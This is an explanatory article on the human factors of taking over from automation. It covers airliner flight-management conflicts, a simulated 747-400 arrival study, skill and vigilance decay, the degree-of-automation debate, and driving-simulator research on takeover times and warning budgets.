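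Speed brakes, panels that increase drag, can resolve the conflict. On the Boeing 747-400 that Johnson describes, only the pilot can deploy them. When the automation is following a planned descent and the speed rises 10 knots above the plan, it displays "DRAG REQUIRED". If the aircraft is still more than 400 feet off the planned path, the system changes mode and follows the target speed instead, even if that breaks an altitude restriction. So a conflict between coupled tasks can cause the automation to change mode without the pilot's command, and the pilot may have to tell air traffic control that the aircraft can't comply.

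### Simulated arrivals at Los Angeles

Johnson reports an attempt to measure such problems by simulating a Boeing 747-400 on its way down from 31,000 feet to land at Los Angeles. Pritchett originally led the project, which ran from 2006 to 2010, and Feigh contributed to it. The simulation therefore develops the ideas in their review and is not an independent test of them. The team compared four divisions of work:

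- **Highly automated:** Instructions from air traffic control go directly into the flight management system. The pilot monitors the flight, operates equipment such as the flaps and landing gear, and completes the checklists. No airliner worked this way at the time.
- **Mostly automated:** The pilot receives the instructions and programs them into the system.
- **Mixed:** The automation follows the route across the ground, while the pilot manages the descent by setting targets for altitude and speed.
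- **Mostly manual:** The pilot sets the targets for heading, altitude and speed. The autopilot and autothrottle still carry them out, so the pilot is not flying by hand.

The pilot was a computer model that worked through a list of actions with set durations and priorities. It had three cognitive control modes. An opportunistic pilot responded only to immediate needs, a tactical pilot made regular checks, and a strategic pilot also tried to anticipate problems. The team limited the pilot to 3, 7 or 50 simultaneous actions, and it never reached the highest limit. The four scenarios were a normal arrival, a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. Each abnormal scenario had three versions, and the team simulated 360 flights in total.

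| Division of work | Mean pilot actions per flight (standard deviation) | Functions held wholly by one agent | Functions with authority and responsibility split | Interruptions to briefings and checklists per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 (327) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 3 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 544 (324) | 15 of 21 (71%) | 2 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 902 (661) | 14 of 21 (67%) | 1 | 0.99 |
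| Mostly manual | 773 (577) | 16 of 21 (76%) | 0 | 1.03 |

The action counts come from flights with the highest workload limit. The mixed division required the most actions because the pilot had to set targets, as in the mostly manual division, and also monitor the automation's part of the work. Automating more of a job can therefore leave the operator with more to do. The two most automated divisions required significantly fewer actions than the mixed one, but they did not differ significantly from the mostly manual one. The standard deviations are large, partly because a strategic pilot did far more monitoring than an opportunistic one.

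Counting actions also leaves out how long they take. The pilot's actions added up to an average of 1,607 seconds in the highly automated division and 2,396 seconds in the mixed one. A normal arrival lasted about 1,660 seconds, so a pilot in the mixed division would have been doing an average of about 1.4 actions at once.

The percentages measure how coherent each division is. The team described the work as 21 functions on four levels, from 10 detailed ones, such as controlling airspeed, up to two overall goals. In the highly automated division, either the pilot or the automation alone held each of the 10 detailed functions and 4 of the 6 on the next level, which gives 14/21, or 67%. Both were involved in the other seven, which were managing the aircraft's energy, managing its communications, and the five broadest functions. But the 67% figure depends on how the team drew up the list, and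 the lowest and highest percentages differ by only two functions.

The zero in the split column also depends on the assumption that the automation is responsible for controlling heading, airspeed and vertical speed. Johnson's team assumed this because regulators certify the automation for these basic tasks. If the pilot were responsible for them too, each division would have three more splits, for totals of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The pilot would then be closer to the position of a Level 2 driver, leaving aside who would be legally liable.

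The splits create monitoring work. In the simulation, an opportunistic pilot skipped this work, and other pilots dropped some of it when they reached their workload limit. The researchers had generally given monitoring a low priority, so the simulation does not show that real pilots would do the same. If they do, a design that depends on the operator's supervision will lose that supervision when the operator is busiest.

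No division was best on every measure. The highly automated one had the most splits but the fewest interruptions, about one every five or six flights. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), another companion to Feigh and Pritchett's review, advises designers to consider such measures together because improving one may worsen another.

The division of tasks that worked best also differed between the abnormal scenarios. When the instruction to descend came late, the aircraft was more than 400 feet from its planned path for about 620 to 650 seconds in the two most automated divisions, compared with 435 seconds in the other two. The flight management system had a limit on its rate of descent, and the team assumed that the pilot would not notice this limit. With the tailwind, the more automated divisions did better because the system adjusted its targets constantly, while the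 pilot did so only at intervals.

Surprisingly, the abnormal scenarios did not increase the pilot's total workload, but the simulation covered only some of the ways a pilot might respond to them. The automation also kept working in every scenario, so the modelled pilot never had to take over after a failure. The simulation therefore provides evidence about the work of coordinating with automation, but does not directly measure how well a person would cope with an emergency takeover.

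## Why can a person not simply take over at once?

An operator can press a disconnect button or grab the steering wheel in a moment, but must first notice that something is wrong, look in the right place, work out what is happening, diagnose the problem and choose a response. The operator then has to stabilise the aircraft or car, and hidden and coupled tasks can slow every one of these steps.

| Step | What the operator does | What hidden tasks add | What coupled tasks add |
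|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realises that something has changed | There may be no cue until the car drifts | The automation's correction may cancel the first signs |
| Look | Checks the road and the instruments | The operator may not know which display matters | Trouble with steering may start with speed, so both need checking |
| Rebuild the picture | Works out position, speed, traffic and what the automation was doing | Recent events that nobody saw are missing from the picture | The operator also needs to know how the automation left the controls |
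| Diagnose | Works out what has failed and what still works | The cause may lie in a function the operator has never heard of | The symptom may appear in a different task from the fault |
| Choose | Picks a response | The response may suit a different mode | Fixing one problem may create another |
| Act | Moves the controls | Unknown software may counteract the input | Automation that is still on may push the other way |
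| Stabilise | Corrects until the motion is steady | A remaining fault can look like a clumsy correction | Each correction disturbs something else |

If each step took half a second, to use an illustrative figure, a car at 108 km/h would travel 105 metres before the driver finished them all. People do not always follow the steps in order. A driver may brake for a lorry before working out why the car did not. This saves time, but the response may be wrong for the fault.

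*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) collects aviation cases in which different steps of a takeover went wrong. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami left the autopilot flying at 2,000 feet while they investigated a landing-gear light that had not come on. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude alert sounded and a radar operator made an ambiguous inquiry, but the crew never noticed the descent and flew into the ground.

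A Swift Aire Lines crew noticed their problem but responded wrongly. Their aircraft had a device that automatically feathered the propeller of an engine that lost power, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. Soon after takeoff from Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered it, and it feathered the right propeller although the right engine had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. People died.

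A person who correctly understands the problem may still act late. In one incident, an autopilot pitched the nose down sharply at 500 feet during an approach. The pilot was fully aware of this but reacted so late that the aircraft was very low when it pulled up. Another pilot saw immediately that the autopilot was turning the wrong way, but the aircraft turned more than 45° before the pilot intervened. The pilots may have been waiting to see whether the automation would correct itself, but the incident reports are too brief to tell.

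### Skill, knowledge and awareness

Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why such takeovers are difficult. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and stepped in when something went wrong. She argued that this arrangement weakens operators' manual skill, their knowledge of the process and their awareness of its current state.

An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly and quickly. When an inexperienced operator does this, the output swings above and below the target. Operators who only monitor lose their feel for how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one when taking over.

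An operator who overcorrects can prolong an error or make it grow. In a simple model, the process is off target by *e* and the operator corrects it by *k* × *e*, leaving an error of (1 − *k*) × *e*. If *k* is 1, the error disappears. If *k* is 1.8, an error of 10 becomes −8, then 6.4, and shrinks slowly. If *k* is 2.2, the same error becomes −12, then 14.4, and keeps growing. An operator who is out of practice also has to wait for the result of each correction, and cannot easily tell whether a bad result comes from a fault or from their own misjudgement.

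Knowledge matters most when the fault is unfamiliar, because the operator then has to work out a new response. Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute for this practice. She reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

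Even an operator with excellent skill and knowledge needs time to build awareness of the process. Operators remember conclusions they have drawn from the readings, such as that a tank will soon be full and a valve will then need closing, rather than the readings themselves. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly does not have this time and must make decisions with very little information.

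A driver needs less than half an hour to take over, because there is less to understand and much of it is visible through the windscreen. Drivers in experiments usually take over within seconds, but on a road they may have only a few seconds to do so.

Bainbridge argued that an operator who takes over needs to be more skilled than average and less busy, because takeovers tend to happen when something is wrong. But automation tends to erode the operator's skills, and the fault adds to their workload. She described the paradox that automating a process gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already controlling it. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice. She thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds.

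Skill also affects how operators feel about the job. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present. Her paper is an argument based on earlier research, so its strength depends on how well people can monitor and how much skill they lose.

### How long can people keep watching?

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, and called such monitoring "humanly impossible". She based this on vigilance experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

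Later research also finds that performance declines, but less absolutely. According to *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partly automated driving, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% in 30 minutes on a monotonous task. Someone who caught 80 targets in 100 at the start would still catch about 65 to 68 at the end. Sustained monitoring is therefore far from impossible, but missing about a third of failures would be unacceptable in an airliner.

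Real failures are also much rarer than laboratory targets. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. A pilot who flew 1,000 hours a year would meet such a failure about once in 10,000 years, so their own experience would give them no reason to watch closely. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

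A driver has more to look at than Mackworth's volunteers, so the laboratory results may not transfer directly. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier road and simulator research as mixed. Partial automation led to unsuitable mental workload in some studies, while in others the workload was similar to that of manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

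### Do pilots lose the skills they stop using?

Airlines suspected early on that automation was eroding pilots' skills. One flight training manager told Wiener and Curry that good first officers became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these pilots moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline doubled their training time on regular routes.

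Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the seven captains and nine first officers averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the previous year. Each pilot had to follow three speed instructions during the arrival. According to the Foundation, they missed the instructed speed by more than 10 knots 4 times out of 48 (8%) with the automation flying and 11 times out of 48 (23%) when flying by hand. They never went off course in either condition.

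The difference in speed control does not prove that the pilots' skills had faded, because even a pilot in full practice would probably be less precise than the automation. The larger problems were mental. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) summarises the study as finding that instrument scanning and manual control were "rusty" but largely intact, while pilots had serious trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. They also struggled to recognise and handle failed instruments. The study therefore supports Bainbridge's concern about knowledge and awareness more strongly than her concern about manual skill.

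Other research suggests that manual skill suffers too. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate. Haslbeck and Hörmann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand from basic instrument readings. Practice predicted their precision better than total flight experience or time since flight school. A long-haul captain with thousands of hours may therefore be less precise than a junior pilot who flies by hand more often.

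Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) cites flight data from one large airline in which 30% of pilots moved the rudder excessively and in repeated cycles after the autopilot disconnected on approach. This resembles the swings that Bainbridge predicted, but without a comparison with pilots who often fly by hand, the figure does not show that automation is the cause. The article also reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on regular flights because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's data monitoring.

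Different flying skills decay at different rates, as Leonidov (2025) points out in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*. Pilots may also lack a skill because nobody taught it to them, so it is too simple to say that pilots forget how to fly. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* links the 2009 crash of Air France 447 to skill loss, but the passage it quotes from the accident report refers to a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude.

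### Surprise and growing demands

A sudden takeover may also startle the operator. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something abrupt and intense, such as a loud alarm, and it can briefly disrupt movement and thought. Surprise occurs when events do not match what the person expected, and the confusion can last until they find an explanation. A quiet mode change can surprise a pilot without startling them. Accidents are poor evidence for how long startle itself delays the operator, because the operator is usually also dealing with surprise, missing information and a difficult fault.

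The work also grows while the operator is trying to catch up. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. The worse the trouble or the faster events move, the more an operator has to monitor, find out and discuss with others. If the automation is awkward to use, it adds to this work when the operator has the least time to spare.

The principle explains why a delay can increase the time a takeover needs as well as reduce the time left for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm becomes unavoidable 60 seconds after a fault begins, and that a takeover needs 10 seconds at first, plus another second for every 4 seconds of delay. After *t* seconds, the operator has 60 − *t* seconds left and needs 10 + *t*/4. At 40 seconds, both are 20. An operator who starts at 45 seconds has 15 seconds left, which would have been enough at the beginning, but the takeover now needs about 21.

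Flight 006 fits this pattern because the captain was too occupied with the falling airspeed to notice the growing bank. But overall demands do not always rise, as Johnson's simulated arrivals showed.

In what Woods and Sarter call "going sour" accidents, a minor problem becomes dangerous through a series of small errors and misunderstandings. A late or bumpy transfer of control can contribute. Woods and Sarter stress that skilled crews usually stop trouble from growing, and they did not measure how steeply demands rise.

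### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

If automation erodes skill and awareness, failures should become harder to handle as automation increases. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They usually divide automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when the machine covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

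In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim with a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and a fourth researcher. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, counting results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical).

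| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. The effect was much stronger in the six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Not all six measured performance after a failure, but among those that did, its correlation with the degree of automation was −0.90. Because the method used rankings, the results show the direction of the effect but not how many seconds or errors a higher degree of automation adds.

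Most of the participants were students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would apply to experts doing complicated work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they picked out the four experiments whose participants were not students and found little support in them for the lumberjack effect. However, at least two of the four had not measured performance after an automation failure.

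Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also reanalysed four studies in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Experts classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation | Technical data could justify almost any classification |
| 2002, first | Mostly engineers, working alone, used procedures with different degrees of automation | Routine work became more efficient; automation had no effect on handling failures, awareness or workload |
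| 2002, second | Licensed crews used manual procedures and three degrees of automation | Awareness rose with automation; handling of failures and workload did not change; operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems |
| 2009 | Automation took a plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when systems failed | Researchers found 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, but not the expected loss of performance |

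The 1998 result challenges the idea of ranking complex work by degree of automation, since a control room may have hundreds of automatic devices doing different things. The second experiment of 2002 challenges the lumberjack effect most directly. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) presents that experiment in full and concludes that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

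Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The automation that helped crews follow procedures never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant.
- The awareness test asked which plant measurements were important, not what their current values were. A crew could pass it through general knowledge.
- The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
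- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning still concluded that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. Their experiment casts doubt on a general rule, but the objection about the valve is decisive for sudden takeovers, because the crews never had to take over from automation that had stopped working.

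Many real emergencies do begin with an equipment fault, as on Flight 006. But there the autopilot masked the problem, whereas the nuclear crews had a system to guide them through their procedures. Automation may make a fault harder or easier to handle, depending on what it shows the operator. In 2021 slides for NASA, Wickens likewise argued that transparency, which helps people understand what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems that a higher degree of automation causes.

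Who uses the automation also matters. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that researchers have established such effects only in trained operators with well-defined tasks, and that nobody yet knows whether they hold for the general public using generative AI. Car drivers fall in between, since they know how to drive but are rarely trained to supervise automation.

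In an air traffic control simulation published in 2025, 192 participants had to prevent conflicts between aircraft. Some had simple automation that highlighted possible conflicts, some had more advanced automation that resolved them, and some had both. The automation failed once. When only the advanced function failed, participants who still had working highlights noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlights. But participants who had only the highlights were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the failure of their automation than those who had only the advanced automation. Losing the simpler automation was more dangerous, apparently because participants had relied on the highlights to guide where they looked.

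## How long do drivers need to take over in experiments?

In experiments, drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to start steering or braking after they receive a takeover request or a hazard appears. This average does not show how well they then drive, how long the slowest drivers need, or what happens when no warning comes.

### How researchers measure a takeover

Most of these experiments take place in a driving simulator and follow a similar plan:

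1. The researchers explain the automation and let the driver practise switching it on and off.
2. The automation drives while the driver does a secondary task, such as reading or playing a game on a tablet, which takes them out of the loop.
3. The car approaches something it cannot handle, such as crashed vehicles blocking the lane, and issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a symbol. The distance to the obstacle at that moment sets the time budget.
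4. Cameras, eye trackers and sensors record when the driver looks up, touches the controls, brakes and steers.

To study silent failures, researchers leave out the request.

Gold and Bengler, in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, advise researchers to keep the obstacle out of sight until the takeover request, so that drivers who happen to glance at the road don't see it early. They also recommend a comparison group that drives manually and sees the obstacle at the same moment. Researchers should measure the quality of the takeover as well as its speed, for instance how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how close the car comes to a collision, and whether the driver checks the mirrors.

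Studies differ in what they count as taking over. Some measure the time until the driver first touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, commonly a steering-wheel angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, prefer the later point because reaching for the wheel is partly a reflex. But even a deliberate swerve does not show that the driver knows whether the next lane is free.

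### Five seconds or seven?

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a moving-base simulator while the automation drove at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring until it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, while the driver was doing a visually demanding task on a screen, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing an accident, and the takeover request sounded. The middle lane was free, so the driver could brake or change lanes. Another group drove manually and met the same accident without a warning sound.

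| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Mean acceleration from braking and swerving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with the shorter time budget acted faster but generally performed worse. Three of them were so overwhelmed that they stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both automated groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first, so they could have hit a vehicle in their blind spot.

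The manual drivers with a 5-second budget took about 1.2 seconds to act, excluding one who moved before the accident was visible. That left them about 3.8 seconds, slightly less than the average driver who braked in the automated 7-second group had. Yet the automated group braked and swerved about twice as hard, so the two extra seconds did not fully make up for having been out of the loop. The exact ratio is uncertain because the manual groups were very small.

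### Seven seconds at 110 km/h

A car at 110 km/h travels 30.6 metres every second, so a 7-second budget gives the driver about 214 metres. The table below shows how much of this distance the car covers during each step if it holds its speed. The first three rows use averages from Gold and colleagues' 7-second group.

The other rows come from *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, who tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a fixed simulator in 2015. They reported the time by which 90% of the drivers had completed each step, which reflects slow drivers better than an average does. These rows are for the most distracted group, who were playing Tetris on a tablet.

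| Step | Time after the request | Distance travelled | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver looks at the road | 0.9 s | 28 m | 186 m |
| Average driver brakes | 3.10 s | 95 m | 119 m |
| Average driver steers | 3.65 s | 112 m | 102 m |
| 90% have looked at the road | 3–4 s | 92–122 m | 92–122 m |
| 90% have hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 183–214 m | 0–31 m |
| 90% have switched off the automation | 7–8 s | 214–244 m | None |
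| 90% have checked a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s | 367–458 m | None |

The average driver has enough room to stop. Stopping from speed *v* in a distance *d* requires a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which for the remaining 119 metres is about 3.9 m/s², firm braking but not an emergency stop. At 8 m/s², roughly a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs 58 metres, so the driver must start braking within about 5.1 seconds of the request. A driver who takes longer can't stop in time and can only swerve, if there is space.

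The 90% figures look much worse, but these drivers had less reason to hurry because they knew the car would keep driving safely after the request until they switched the automation off. With a fixed obstacle ahead, they might have been faster. Some still did not take over within 10 seconds, and the car then stopped by itself. Among drivers who had only been monitoring the automation, 90% had their hands on the wheel within about 2.5 seconds.

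Kuehn and colleagues treated drivers' first glances at the mirror and speedometer as signs that they were regaining awareness of the traffic. These glances came up to 5 seconds later than those of people who had been driving manually. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering was still settling long after they had taken over. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel and officially in control well before they know what is behind them or can steer steadily.

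### What makes takeovers faster or slower?

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. To find out what caused the differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

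| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a tablet or phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
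| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Holding a phone delays takeover far more than using a screen on the dashboard, because the driver has to put the phone down and move their arms. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may react more slowly but compensate by driving more cautiously and taking over even when they don't have to.

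All these takeover times are harder to interpret because they depend on the time budget. Drivers take longer when they have more time, because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. A driver who takes a long time may therefore be careful rather than incapable, and one who takes over quickly may be braking hard in a panic.

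Eriksson and Stanton's work shows that takeover time depends heavily on urgency. According to Zhang and colleagues, Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier experiments and found that the most common time budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, with average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), they then tested drivers who faced no emergency. Takeovers in their simulator lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, as The Irish Times reported in *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*, and drivers with a secondary task took much longer than those without one. At 110 km/h, a car travels 58 metres in 1.9 seconds and 785 metres in 25.7 seconds.

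A system that hands over at a planned point, such as the end of a motorway, has to suit people who respond at their own pace, even though the slowest driver in that experiment might have taken over faster in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers for working only from the mean or median, since half of all drivers need longer than the median.

### How much time should the car give?

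Drivers given very little notice usually fail to take over safely. In a simulator experiment summarised by iMotions, a company that sells research software, people were watching a video when they had to take control. Few of those given 2 seconds' notice got past the hazard safely, but most of those given 5 or 8 seconds did.

The newest systematic review, by Liang and colleagues (*Human Factors*, 2026), covers 100 articles. In its comparison of time budgets, most of the recommendations from experiments were between 7 and 10 seconds, but the full range was 5 to 15. The recommendations differ partly because the researchers had different goals. One team wanted a budget that was both safe and efficient, and chose 10 seconds after testing budgets of up to a minute. Another asked elderly people about their experience, and the participants preferred 45 seconds over 15.

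Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits everyone. They propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In ten of the experiments, the recommended budget averaged 8.65 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, which leaves a buffer of 6 seconds. The review therefore suggests that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

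This ratio is uncertain because the buffer depends partly on which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten experiments, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. For example, researchers who tested 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, and others who tested 4 and 8 recommended 8. A more direct experiment compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate.

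The review finds that outcomes worsen when the time budget is unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. A longer budget also requires the car to detect the problem earlier. At 110 km/h, a 10-second budget requires it to recognise an obstacle 306 metres away.

### When no warning comes

In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers without a takeover request responded on average only about 0.6 seconds later than those with one. But drivers who never took over have no takeover time, so this average leaves out the worst result of a silent failure.

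*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Each participant made two drives. In one, they read words on signs above the road, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they read the signs and also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. When the automation failed in the drive with the search task, participants took longer to take over and left their lane more often. Their eyes moved erratically, presumably because they were looking for information on both the road and the dashboard.

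Watching the road helps, but drivers who supervise a Level 2 system may still respond late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards significantly later with the automation on than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard fully developed.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

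In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attentive driver is enough. They used a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat helped create the impression of highly reliable Level 2 automation, a method called "Wizard of Oz". The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Participants received a reminder to watch the road if they looked away too often or for too long.

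The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told drivers that the system could not handle objects in the lane and that drivers had to intervene. In the two experiments with this set-up, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the videos of these drivers in more detail:

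| Group | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Required to keep their hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Allowed to take their hands off | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| High trust that the automation would handle the situation | 21 of 46 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 0 of 30 |

Keeping their hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer sooner. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

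The drivers also had a chance to respond before the final few seconds. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it. The vehicle ahead then hid it until the car was about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away. In the larger of the two experiments, the typical driver first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but started to steer only about 1.5 seconds before. Part of this delay is reasonable, because the object was out of sight for several seconds. But almost all of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act.

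Drivers can therefore see a hazard and be physically ready to respond, yet wait for the car to deal with it because they misjudge what the automation will do. Cameras and steering-wheel sensors can detect where drivers are looking and whether they are holding the wheel, but not whether they understand that they need to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take an active part.

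Attention still matters, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had watched the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. Hands on the wheel might also help in other emergencies, such as when the automation suddenly steers the wrong way. The evidence for a link with trust is weaker, because participants rated their trust after the event, and crashing may have affected their answers.

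Pipkorn and colleagues call the stationary object a known system limit and reserve "silent failure" for a malfunction, but the driver gets no warning in either case. A related test-track study that Pipkorn (2021) presented used a similar hidden object, but with a Level 3 system that issued a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before a collision. Crashes were less common in that study. The request alerted drivers early and made clear that the car would not deal with the problem. The drivers' role also differed between the studies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the warning.

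### Do short averages show that takeover is feasible?

If people take over in 2 or 3 seconds on average, a car that gives 7 or 10 seconds' notice might seem safe enough, and some evidence supports this. In the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, when an emergency arose just after the takeover request, drivers with automation braked as promptly as manual drivers. Collisions and other critical situations were about as common in both groups. Takeovers can also be faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. If the drivers were the manufacturers' own test drivers, as is usual in such data, they were probably much more alert than ordinary owners.

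But an average is a poor guide to slow responders, because takeover times are skewed, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. With a 7-second budget, Gold and colleagues measured an average steering time of 3.65 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. If, for illustration, these times followed a skewed log-normal distribution, about 14% of drivers would need more than 5 seconds to start steering, and about 2% would need more than 7. At 110 km/h, a driver who starts steering at 5 seconds is 61 metres from the obstacle. The sample was too small to estimate these percentages reliably, but even 2% would be a high failure rate for a system that makes thousands of requests a day.

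The average also doesn't measure how well drivers take over. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who took over from automation braked and swerved more than twice as hard as manual drivers with the same time budget, and most of those who changed lanes did not check their blind spot. The researchers had kept that lane clear.

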